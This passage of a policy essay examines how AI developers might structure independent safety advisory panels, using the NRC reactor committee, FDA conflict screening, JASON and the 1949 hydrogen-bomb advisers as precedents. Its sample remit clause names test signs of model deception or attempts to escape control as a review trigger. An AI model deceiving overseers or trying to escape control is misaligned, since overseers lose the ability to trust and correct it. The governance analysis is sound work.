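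The NRC then wrote the change into its regulations through a rule published on November 17, 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports that the rule limits the committee to the reviews the NRC considers legally required. It ends the automatic referral of licence renewals, the three-yearly review of NRC safety research, and the committee's right to propose a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. The Commission can still ask for a particular study. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by December 17.

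A member worried about an operating reactor will then probably have to persuade the commissioners to ask for a review. The member may be able to dispute this, since the 1957 law mentions existing reactors as well as proposed ones. But the NRC's interpretation of the law stands, at least until someone challenges it.

In September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the planned rule under the title "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". In its November announcement, which Newsroom America carried in *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the NRC spoke of modernizing the committee's role and focusing its expertise.

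The rule also excludes emergency planning outside the plant from the committee's reviews, as unrelated or only tangential to a reactor's safety. Halnon had given a reason for such a limit in June, saying that the committee follows radioactive material until it no longer endangers the public and that evacuation plans belong to other authorities. That division of labour is sensible, but the gap the committee found in 1966 was in emergency planning, and a committee confined to reactor systems might not have looked there.

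Congress may make the change more permanent by passing the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, which would write the order's directive into law. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not yet acted on it. Under the draft that Bowen and colleagues examined, the committee would review only applications that the NRC specifically referred to it.

Supporters of the narrowing say the committee uses scarce expertise on familiar questions. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the rule directs the committee's expertise to where it matters most and helps the agency decide on time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), which promotes advanced reactors, had already urged the Commission to steer the committee towards novel and safety-significant issues. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, called the reviews lengthy, often redundant and of low safety value. Licence renewals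 are the best example, since the committee had reviewed all 89 that the NRC had approved by July 2025. The NRC expects the rule to save $16.1 million in total, or somewhat under $400,000 a year on its annualized estimate.

Opponents worry mainly about who chooses what the committee reviews. Bowen and colleagues argue that the commissioners lack the committee's technical range and would rely on their staff, who might not want their work examined. They also fear political pressure. The administration has fired one commissioner without cause, and others have told Congress that they worry about being next. Many of the new designs use sodium, helium or molten salt instead of water, so the NRC faces technologies with little operating experience behind them, much as regulators did in the 1950s.

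The two sides are closer on routine cases than this suggests. Bowen and colleagues agree that most licence renewals and repeat designs don't need a review. They would let the committee decline to review them, and insist only that it has the final say.

That seems the better arrangement, because the committee has shown that it can shorten its own list. Every member used to read each document to decide whether the committee should review it. Now one specialist makes a recommendation and the others discuss it, so they can get through five or six documents in a meeting. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) credits parallel reviews, better management and the committee's engagement with cutting construction permit schedules by up to eight months. None of these administrative changes required the committee to give up its right to start a review.

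The committee's leaders haven't resisted. Halnon said that the rule reflects the committee's mission, and he told the commissioners in June that the committee's first measure of success was whether it had met the schedule. He may well believe both. But the commissioners appoint the members, so a chairman who objected might not have said so. The chairman of a panel appointed by an AI developer would be in the same position.

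### The panel that was to verify AGI

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, announced a new agreement that gave outside experts a very narrow role. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed it, and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research could also end then.

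This remit's one strength was that it named a single event that made review compulsory. But only OpenAI, not the panel, could trigger the review, by declaring that it had reached AGI. The panel's task was then to say whether the system was AGI, not whether it was safe to train or release.

The announcement named no members and didn't explain who would choose them, and neither company appears to have named any since. An early declaration of AGI might therefore have left the companies looking for experts when they needed an answer. The companies revised their agreement in April 2026, and accounts differ on how this affected the panel. If OpenAI's payments no longer depend on AGI, the panel has little left to decide. Either way, the parties to a contract can agree to end a panel that exists only in that contract.

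### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act lets outside experts act without being asked, a power the American reactor committee is losing. The act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under Article 90, the panel does this by sending the office a "qualified alert" on its own initiative.

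To issue an alert, the panel needs reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole Union, or that it meets the Act's test for a model with "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The alert must give reasons, name a contact at the developer, describe the facts that worry the panel, and include any other information the panel considers relevant, which can be information it gathered on its own initiative.

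After an alert, the European Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then assess the matter. It can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model, and in serious cases require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

The Commission may investigate after an alert, but the Act doesn't oblige it to. Still, an alert is a formal, reasoned document from experts whom the law requires to be independent of AI developers, and an official who ignored one would have to explain why if the model later caused harm.

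This panel would be of limited use to a developer in a critical window. It advises a regulator and does not take part in the developer's discussion about whether to resume training. It might also not hear about a half-trained model until long after the decision. A company's own panel could learn of the problem sooner if the company had agreed to tell it.

### A sample remit clause

The clause below combines a short list of compulsory reviews with a right for others to start one. The numbers are guesses that a company would need to adjust.

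> The company must ask for the panel's advice before it (a) resumes training, testing or internal use of a model that it paused because of a safety incident; (b) continues to train a model after tests have produced signs of deception, or of attempts to escape control, that its researchers cannot explain; (c) releases a model when its own risk report leaves a severe danger unresolved; or (d) removes or weakens a safeguard on which an earlier safety decision relied. Management may ask the panel about any other decision, and the board, the head of any safety team or any two panel members may also start a review. Any employee may send a concern to the panel's secretary, who must pass it to every member within 24 hours, and management may not screen these messages. Each week the company must send the panel a list of safety incidents, unexplained test results and decisions expected within the next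 30 days. Only the panel may decline a review, and only if the review raises nothing new; it must record its reason. The company may stop or restrict a model at any time without asking the panel. The panel must advise within seven days. If it does not, the company may decide without its advice and must record that it did so. Only the board may shorten the list in (a) to (d), and it must give the panel 60 days' notice and publish the change.

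Paragraph 1(a) would have covered the Hugging Face case if OpenAI had paused its tests for safety reasons after the server crash. OpenAI would then have had to consult the panel before resuming them. If the company had treated the crash as an ordinary bug, the paragraph would not have applied, and the weekly notice would have been the panel's best chance of learning about the crash. That notice might have arrived after the tests restarted, so a company whose agents run unattended could reasonably send incident notices daily.

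Paragraph 5 follows Kennedy's suggestion of 1962. Paragraph 8 responds to what happened to the reactor committee, whose official description dropped its own-initiative reviews months before the NRC published a rule about them. A board could still shorten the list, but only openly and without haste.

The longer the list, the more of the members' time the company also has to buy. If the clause led to ten reviews a year at five working days each, each member would give 50 days plus the time to read the weekly notices. That is about half of what the NRC asks of its committee members, but still a lot to ask of someone with another job. A company that can't find people on those terms should shorten the list before it makes consultation optional, because a short compulsory list at least guarantees that the panel sees the decisions on it.

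## Choosing members and handling conflicts of interest

A company that appoints agreeable members will tend to get the advice it wants, even if the panel's remit covers the right decisions. The panel's independence depends on who appoints its members, how long they serve, who pays them and who can remove them.

### Appointment, terms, pay and removal

Management knows the field and can appoint members quickly, but it would be choosing people who may soon tell it to stop, and people tend to trust the judgement of those who agree with them. The board is under a little less pressure to launch on schedule, though directors often rely on management to suggest candidates. A panel can also choose its own new members, as JASON and Anthropic's trustees do. This limits management's influence, but someone still has to pick the first members, and the panel may choose people who share its blind spots.

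The FDA's procedure is more open. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes it in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). The FDA usually publishes a request for nominations, although its commissioner and the health secretary can also appoint members directly. Standing members serve for up to four years, and the FDA can bring in people with special knowledge as temporary members for a single meeting.

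Renewable terms give members a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. A single long term avoids this, but someone who last worked on a frontier model four years ago may know little about how current ones behave. A single three-year term seems a reasonable compromise.

Most FDA advisers are paid by the agency, not by the drug companies whose products they review. Members of an AI developer's panel would be paid by the company they advise unless it set up an independent way to pay them. Asking members to serve for free wouldn't solve the problem, because only people who are wealthy or whose employers would give them the time could serve 50 days a year.

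The power to remove members can undo all the other protections. FDA rules allow removal for good cause, including demonstrated bias that keeps a member from giving objective advice. The rule is sensible, but someone has to decide who is biased. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines. He had written that most had received substantial funding from drug companies. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, cites a later analysis in which the rate of conflicts on that committee fell from nearly 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Kennedy and the researchers may have counted different things. A developer could still use a vague conflict rule in the same way, to dismiss members whose advice it disliked.

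### Google's council of 2019

Google's outside council failed over its membership before the council gave any advice. On March 26, 2019, the company announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members included Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her appointment, mainly because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Others objected to the head of a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, declined his seat. Google dissolved the council on April 4.

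Perhaps Google should have vetted its choices better, or perhaps it gave in too easily to its own staff. Either way, it announced the full list before it knew whether employees, or even all the members, would accept it. The council's broad remit made the problem worse, because people will reasonably ask whose values are represented on a council that discusses the social effects of technology in general. A panel that interprets odd test results can justify each member by their expertise.

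Many AI safety researchers have taken strong public positions on whether companies should be building advanced AI models at all, and employees may object to appointing some of them. A developer could invite comments on a shortlist for two weeks before appointing anyone, so that it hears objections while it can still act on them without embarrassment. It would not have to agree with them.

### How the FDA screens its advisers

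Before each meeting, FDA advisers fill in a form about their investments, jobs, grants and consulting work, and those of their spouses and dependent children. Staff look for financial conflicts and "appearance issues", such as a close relationship with someone at the company under review. The FDA's 2016 draft guidance, *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations*, covers members who have no disqualifying investment but might still seem partial.

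If the staff find a problem, the FDA can exclude the member from that meeting. If it needs the member's expertise enough, it can instead grant a waiver for a financial conflict or an authorization for the appearance of a conflict. It has to publish waivers at least 15 days before the meeting, but it doesn't publish authorizations.

GAO examined 17 meetings held between June 2018 and May 2025 by the committees that review opioids. The FDA sent members 496 invitations to these meetings. Conflicts led to 15 recusals, one waiver and seven authorizations. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, less than 5% of that person's investments excluding property. Conflicts were more common on the cancer drugs committee, which had 57 recusals among 673 invited members, or about 8%, and 24 waivers.

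These figures depend on what members choose to report. FDA officials told GAO that they don't check the forms against other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. The form can also miss indirect ties. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that at 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one committee member representing patients or consumers was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At about 11% of the meetings, the money came from the maker of the drug under review. The section of the form that might have revealed these ties, "Other Involvements," takes up about 2% of it.

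Outsiders can't easily judge the FDA's decisions either. The agency used to publish a ten-step procedure for deciding whether a member had a financial conflict, but it withdrew the procedure for updating in 2019 and has not issued a replacement. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for the replacement and explain its current method in the meantime, and the health department agreed.

### How conflicted advisers vote

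The most detailed study of voting is Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). It covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 drug committee members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Pham-Kanter used the members' declared interests to estimate how different financial ties changed the odds that a member would vote for the sponsor, the company seeking approval for its drug.

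The table gives her odds ratios, which compare members who had a tie with members who had none. The last column shows what they would mean for a hypothetical question on which a member with no ties is equally likely to vote either way. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tie had no effect.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a pro-sponsor vote | p-value | Chance of a pro-sponsor vote, if 50% without ties |
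|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

Members with ties only to the sponsor tended to favour it, and those on its advisory boards favoured it strongly. Pham-Kanter found no clear bias among members who also had ties to competitors. Someone who works for several companies has less reason to please any one of them. But the estimate for members with these wider ties (1.16) is not very far from the estimate for those tied only to the sponsor (1.49), and the study may have been unable to detect a small bias in the first group. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, a medical publisher, that "not all ties are alike" and that excluding people by a simple count of ties would lose good advisers along with bad ones.

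Looser ties seem to matter less. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017) examined 385 FDA meetings from 2008 to 2014. At 27% of them, a voting member had been authorized to take part despite the appearance of a conflict of interest. Xu and colleagues found no link between these appearance issues and votes, and leaving out those members would have changed one result, to a tie. Peter Lurie, one of the researchers, later told the FDA that the study was "not highly powered", so it could have missed a modest effect (*Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH*, 2024).

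The relationship between members' financial ties and their votes can look much stronger in a single meeting than across many. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) found only a small relationship across many meetings. But at a 2005 meeting it described, on a group of painkillers suspected of causing heart attacks, members with financial ties to the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. The pattern was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of speaking in favour of the product.

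### Bias or knowledge?

None of these studies can show whether a conflicted member voted wrongly. An expert who has advised a drug's maker may favour the drug because of the money. She may instead know the drug better than her colleagues and be right about it, or the company may have hired her because she already liked it. All three would produce the same odds ratio, so a researcher would need to measure each member's skill separately from bias to distinguish them. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference abstract, outlines a way to do this but gives no results.

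The studies also omit the members whom the FDA excluded, who probably had the most serious conflicts. Lurie compared this to judging a sieve by what slips through it. The effects in the voting data may be modest because the screening was fairly effective, so they are not evidence that a panel without any screening would do as well.

Stricter screening can also make a panel less expert. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that conflicted members of FDA committees were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the agency's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely under a broader one. A member's expertise predicted votes better than either measure of conflict. They also found that when Congress in effect shut out conflicted members, average expertise on the committees fell sharply and votes for approval went up. Other things may have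 changed at the FDA in the same years, but less expert members may well find it harder to see what is wrong with a confident presentation.

The advisers seem to have shared this concern. McComas and colleagues (2005) surveyed them and found that many were more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by those with minor conflicts, though advisers have an interest in saying so. GAO also reported in 2008 that the FDA struggled to recruit qualified people without conflicts, but thought it might have found more of them by searching more widely.

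### AI experts and their ties

AI has fewer experts than medicine, and a larger share of them have worked for the companies under review. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the developers.

Shares are a particular problem because people who leave AI companies usually can't sell them straight away, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. A researcher who left OpenAI two years ago might hold stock worth far more than any panel fee. She would lose money if she sat on OpenAI's panel and her advice delayed a valuable launch, but she might gain if she sat on Anthropic's panel and delayed one there. Koivula and Tlaie also warn about assessors who hope for a job at the company they are assessing.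 Assessors are unlikely to report such hopes on a disclosure form.

The FDA results raise another problem for a developer's panel. The members who leaned most strongly towards a sponsor were those who sat on its advisory boards, and an outside panel is an advisory board of the company whose model it reviews. Some of that lean probably arises because companies invite people who already think well of them, and a more independent appointment process could reduce this effect. The rest may come from fees, friendships or the pleasure of being consulted. If so, even a member who joins with no ties will acquire one by serving, which is another reason to limit members to a single term.

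Opinions can bias members too. A National Academies report on the FDA's committees discussed intellectual bias alongside financial conflicts of interest. On an AI panel, a biased member could be someone who has argued for years that all frontier training should stop, or someone who has dismissed the dangers as science fiction. Excluding everyone with a public position would remove many of the people who have thought hardest about the question. A panel can include such people as long as they don't all lean the same way and each could say what evidence would change their mind.

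### The dispute over paying evaluators

This became a practical question for AI companies on September 18, 2026, when Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work of Anthropic's first embedded evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly because it was urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

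Accenture and Anthropic had been running a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. When NPR asked about the potential conflict, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, neither of which mentioned it.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter about embedded evaluators. They said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or tie its pay to its findings. Accenture appears not to meet the condition on other business. Anthropic's direct funding would break the rule on pay only if Accenture earned more for a favourable result, and nobody has reported that it does.

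Anthropic's choice has some merit. A consulting firm can probably supply evaluators faster than a small nonprofit can hire them, and a firm with thousands of clients depends less on keeping any one of them. The joint business group weakens that independence, because its managers presumably want to keep Anthropic happy.

METR, by contrast, refuses payment from AI companies. It evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic was discussing a role for METR in embedded evaluation that METR would fund itself. Refusing money removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but social ones remain because the field is small. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, is among the critics who doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. METR itself disclosed in one of its reports that it works in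 a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff.

Developers may also soon worsen one kind of conflict of interest. They worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described a proposal to stop evaluators from working at two companies at once. This would help protect secrets, but it would also give each evaluator an exclusive tie to one company, the kind of tie that Pham-Kanter linked to biased votes. The same trade-off would apply to panel members who see trade secrets. The best a company can do may be to let members keep academic, government or other work that doesn't depend on any AI developer.

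### A workable set of rules

A developer could start with an appointments committee of two directors who have no management role and one person named by an outside body, such as a national academy of science. The committee would take public nominations. Management could object to a candidate in writing but could block one only for a stated security reason. On a panel of six members serving single three-year terms, two seats would open each year. The first members would need terms of one, two and three years to start the rotation.

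Only the appointments committee could remove a member, and only for hiding a conflict, breaking confidentiality or repeatedly failing to take part. It would have to give its reasons to the remaining members. Even frequent disagreement with management would not count as bias.

Each member would receive the same fixed fee, with no shares, bonuses or other work from the company. At a hypothetical rate of $2,000 a day, six members each working 50 days a year would cost $600,000 a year. The company could pay three years' fees in advance to a university or foundation, which would then pay the members. The money would still come from the company, but management could not cut it off after an unwelcome review. Members would also agree not to take a job with the company for two years after leaving the panel.

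The rules on ties need to be specific enough that nobody has to debate them in the middle of a critical window:

| Tie | Rule |
|---|---|
| Current job, shares or paid work with the developer or a rival | Cannot serve |
| Past job with the developer | Can serve two years after leaving, once all shares are sold; sits out reviews of his or her own former work |
| Past job with a rival | Can serve once all shares are sold |
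| Spouse or partner employed by the developer or a rival | Cannot serve |
| Close friend at the developer | Discloses it; sits out if the friend is responsible for the decision under review |
| Employer or advocacy group funded by a developer | Discloses the amount; the appointments committee decides |
| Strong public views on AI risk | Discloses them and serves |

Some good candidates would fail these tests because they can't yet sell their shares. The appointments committee could grant an exception for a small holding if it published the reason. It should be very reluctant to do so for shares in the developer itself.

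Members would disclose their ties when they join and update their disclosures every three months, and the panel's secretary would check these against public records. The 15 days' notice the FDA gives for a conflict-of-interest waiver would take up all the time available for an urgent decision, so the panel has to do this work in advance. When the company calls a review, members would report only what had changed, and the panel's chair would decide within a day who sits out. The appointments committee would decide whether the chair sits out. The company would publish members' names and the general nature of their ties, and the panel would record every recusal.

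A member excluded over a conflict of interest may still have knowledge the others need. The FDA lets guest speakers with conflicts address a committee without a formal waiver if they declare their interests at the meeting. A panel could similarly let a conflicted expert answer technical questions but require them to leave before the others discuss what to advise.

Three of the six members should be able to read the technical evidence about a model's behaviour. If each technical member independently has a 30% chance of having to sit out a given review, the chance that all of them are absent is 9% with two such members and about 3% with three. The other seats could go to a computer security specialist, someone who has investigated accidents in aviation or nuclear power, and someone who has made urgent decisions in a large organisation. The company could also keep a list of screened alternates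 in subjects such as biological weapons and call on them when needed, much as the FDA adds temporary members.

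## Security clearances for outside advisers

A specialist in biological weapons may have no conflicts of interest and still be of little use in an urgent decision, because some of the evidence may be classified. She can see it only if she has a security clearance. The developer can't grant her one, and the government usually takes months to decide.

Security clearances let outside advisers work on secret questions, but they also give the government power over advisers who depend on them. The history of two groups of American scientists shows both effects. JASON has studied secret military questions since 1960. In the autumn of 1949, the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission had only weeks to advise on whether the United States should try to build a hydrogen bomb.

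### How a clearance works

A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor any application for a US clearance, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026), a guide for companies that sell to the government. The applicant fills in a long form about her past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check her answers, and officials called adjudicators then decide whether to trust her with secrets. The most relevant levels here are Secret and Top Secret.

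ClearanceJobs (2026), a recruitment site for people with clearances, published the Pentagon's latest average times for contractors' employees:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Other official figures are much lower, but they cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for investigations at the level that includes Top Secret and 40 days at the level that includes Secret. *DCSA Processing Times* (Jones, 2026) cites a government-wide average of 205 days for a Top Secret clearance from start to finish.

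A panel member has to wait for the whole clearance process to finish. A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, about 35 times as long as a seven-day review. Someone who applied on the day she joined the panel would spend more than a fifth of a three-year term waiting.

Agencies can let people start work after a preliminary check, but even the target for this is 45 days for most high-risk jobs, and agencies have until 2028 to meet it. Transferring an existing clearance is much faster. It takes about two days between parts of the Pentagon, though the council can't yet report a figure for other departments. A developer that may need classified advice at short notice should therefore recruit some members who already hold clearances. It should arrange the transfers in advance, because ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert from the automated checks on cleared people can block a move to new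 work.

A clearance makes an adviser eligible to see classified information, but she also needs a "need to know", so whoever controls the information must agree that her work requires it. A physicist with a Top Secret clearance for work on submarines could not demand the results of a government test of an AI model's knowledge of viruses. The agencies that run such tests would have to agree beforehand that a panel review is a valid reason to see the results. The panel would also need an approved room and approved computers, because nobody may read classified documents on a laptop at home.

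### JASON's summer studies

In the late 1950s, the physicist John Wheeler proposed that a few dozen leading academics give the government frank scientific advice. *Why did Defense end its contract with the legendary Jason group?* (Mecklin, 2019) describes how the group met each June and July, starting in 1960. All the original members were physicists, and several later won Nobel prizes. Some wanted to serve their country or reduce the danger of nuclear war. Others liked hard puzzles, access to secrets and the pay, which was $850 a day by the mid-2000s.

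JASON's members choose their own colleagues. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) argued that this stops officials from filling the group with political allies, although it doesn't guarantee that the group will be right. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that then oversaw JASON, tried to choose new members, and JASON refused. According to Physics World, the dispute nearly closed the group. It ended when MITRE, a nonprofit, took over JASON's management and began answering to a more senior Pentagon official.

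Government agencies order studies through MITRE's contract. Customers have included the Central Intelligence Agency, the Census Bureau and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Most of the reports are classified or otherwise restricted. The public ones include a 2020 study of how large groups of satellites interfere with astronomy.

Agencies sometimes withhold unclassified reports as well. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reported that the Department of Agriculture refused to release one on crop production, and FAS described DARPA's refusal to release another called "Counterspace". Government lawyers argued in both cases that the reports were part of internal deliberations. Advisers who avoid classified material therefore can't assume that the public will see what they write.

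JASON's best-known influence was on the United States' decision in the 1990s about whether to join a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. Joining could weaken the country's defences if its weapons would become unreliable without tests. JASON concluded that the country no longer needed tests to keep its arsenal viable, and Mecklin cites this as part of the reason President Clinton signed the treaty in 1996. Physicists without clearances couldn't have checked their opinions against the design of the weapons.

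JASON has also made serious mistakes. Critics condemned some of its Vietnam War work on ethical grounds, including a study of the possible use of tactical nuclear weapons, and some of the scientists involved later agreed with them. The group's influence is hard to judge from outside. A former intelligence official told Defense News about coming across one JASON study in more than a decade, and said its findings "didn't really represent reality".

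Summer studies suit questions that can wait, because JASON's members teach for most of the year and an agency has to define its question and pay for a study before they gather. This works well for a subject such as the ageing of plutonium in warheads, which changes little in a few months. A developer partway through training a model, with a week to make a decision, would usually find the members at their separate universities. JASON now holds at least four meetings a year, but if they are evenly spaced, the next one could still be three months away. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*, a record of JASON's management contract, also mentions "letter studies", which are presumably shorter than standard studies.

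### The 2019 cancellation

In late March 2019, days before JASON's five-year management contract expired, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for a new one. It offered to pay for a single study instead. Other agencies had been ordering their studies through the same contract, so they risked losing access to JASON too. The head of the NNSA, which had studies under way, asked her staff to find out more about the cancellation.

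The Pentagon told Defense News that its needs had changed, that it now required only one study and that this made the most economic sense. Aftergood saw the decision as part of a wider effort by federal agencies to limit independent scientific advice. There is no public evidence that a particular JASON report provoked the cancellation. The group was still vulnerable, because one office could end an arrangement that served many agencies.

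Within weeks, in June, the NNSA awarded MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract for three studies, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). The studies covered plutonium ageing, the detection of nuclear explosions and the cybersecurity of operating equipment. Defense Daily reported in January 2020 that the agency was extending the work for up to a year. Members of Congress from both parties protested the cancellation, and Congress then directed the Pentagon to keep consulting JASON. When the Pentagon requested no money for this in the 2021 budget, the House of Representatives added $3 million.

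JASON returned to a Pentagon contract in February 2021. The contract allowed up to $47 million of work, and studies could be ordered under it until August 27, 2026. In May 2026 the Pentagon began looking for a federally funded or university-affiliated research centre to manage the group next. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a copy of the Pentagon's notice, describes a group of about 70 scholars and calls for the new manager to provide classified facilities. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a successor contract.

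The Pentagon has also merged two of its other advisory bodies, the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. The new board is meant to give faster technical assessments, according to *Mitch Nikolich, James Gosler Join DOW Science, Technology & Innovation Board* (Edwards, 2026). Speed is a reasonable aim, but the merger is another reminder that the official who receives the advice often decides which advisory bodies to keep.

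### The hydrogen bomb question of 1949

On September 23, 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, then known as "the Super". It would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but nobody yet knew how to make one work.

The Atomic Energy Commission already had a cleared outside panel, the General Advisory Committee. Its nine members were mostly university scientists, and its chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The commissioners held the formal authority but had almost always followed the committee's advice on technical questions.

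In late September, Oppenheimer wrote that the committee's members doubted they could foresee how the public and the government would respond to the Soviet test, and he expected them to return to the subject in December. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes the pressure that brought the meeting forward. On October 5, Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, called for an effort comparable to the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez travelled to Washington to lobby for it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, warned that the Soviet Union might succeed first.

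The Commission sent its questions on October 21. They included whether the United States would use a Super if it had one, whether the weapon would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs, and what scientists, facilities and money it would require. Eight members met from October 28 to 30. They heard from a diplomat about the Soviet Union, from the physicist Hans Bethe about the technical obstacles and from military leaders about the weapon's possible uses. They finished their report on October 30, nine days after the Commission sent its questions.

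*General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949) gave an imaginative and concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It warned, however, that only a full test, not theory, could settle whether a design would work. If one did, adding more deuterium would make it more powerful without any obvious limit. All eight advisers agreed that it would be wrong, at that moment, to commit the country to an all-out effort.

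The members disagreed about whether the United States should give up the weapon unconditionally. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed a majority annex saying it should. They wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced", because it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. They hoped American restraint would set an example.

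Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates, signed a minority annex. They condemned the hydrogen bomb even more harshly than the majority had, but proposed that the United States invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. Such a pledge might not need inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb and others would probably detect the explosion. The commissioners told Truman that the two men would give up the bomb only if the Soviet Union did the same.

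Galison and Bernstein find gaps in both arguments. The minority implied that the United States would need the hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union built one, without explaining why atomic bombs would no longer be enough. Neither annex explained why the committee had supported slow research on the weapon since 1947 and now opposed it. The historians blame this partly on "a rushed weekend". The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe but had written to Oppenheimer that he couldn't conclude that the country should not go ahead. The report doesn't mention his view.

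More time might have improved the committee's reasoning without changing its advice. When the committee met again in early December, no member wanted to alter what he had signed in October.

### Secrecy and Truman's decision

The committee wanted the public to know about the choice, so it recommended declassifying enough for the government to explain the weapon's destructive power and main fuel. It recommended keeping secret how to ignite the weapon and the role of tritium, a form of hydrogen. Because the members had access to all of this information, they could judge which facts would help a foreign weapons designer and which would only help citizens understand the decision.

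The commissioners split three to two against developing the bomb, but all five agreed that public discussion was necessary and desirable. They told Truman in a memorandum that a general discussion would reveal no secrets because the principles were already well known (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*).

Truman kept even the existence of the question secret. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, a senator mentioned the bomb on television on November 1, but nobody followed it up in print for nearly three weeks. When fuller newspaper accounts appeared in mid-January, Truman pressed for a quick decision before a public debate could develop.

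The committee's members accepted an order to keep their advice secret, and most of them went home. The bomb's supporters also kept the secret but continued to lobby inside the government. McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief, and Strauss wrote to him as well. Rabi later complained that the other side had broken the rules. Galison and Bernstein argue in response that Oppenheimer was lobbying too, and that the supporters had no official committee through which to make their case.

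Need-to-know rules also limited what people inside the debate could contribute. George Kennan, the diplomat who briefed the committee on the Soviet Union, was supposed to help judge whether the United States needed a larger kind of bomb, but he never knew how many atomic bombs it had.

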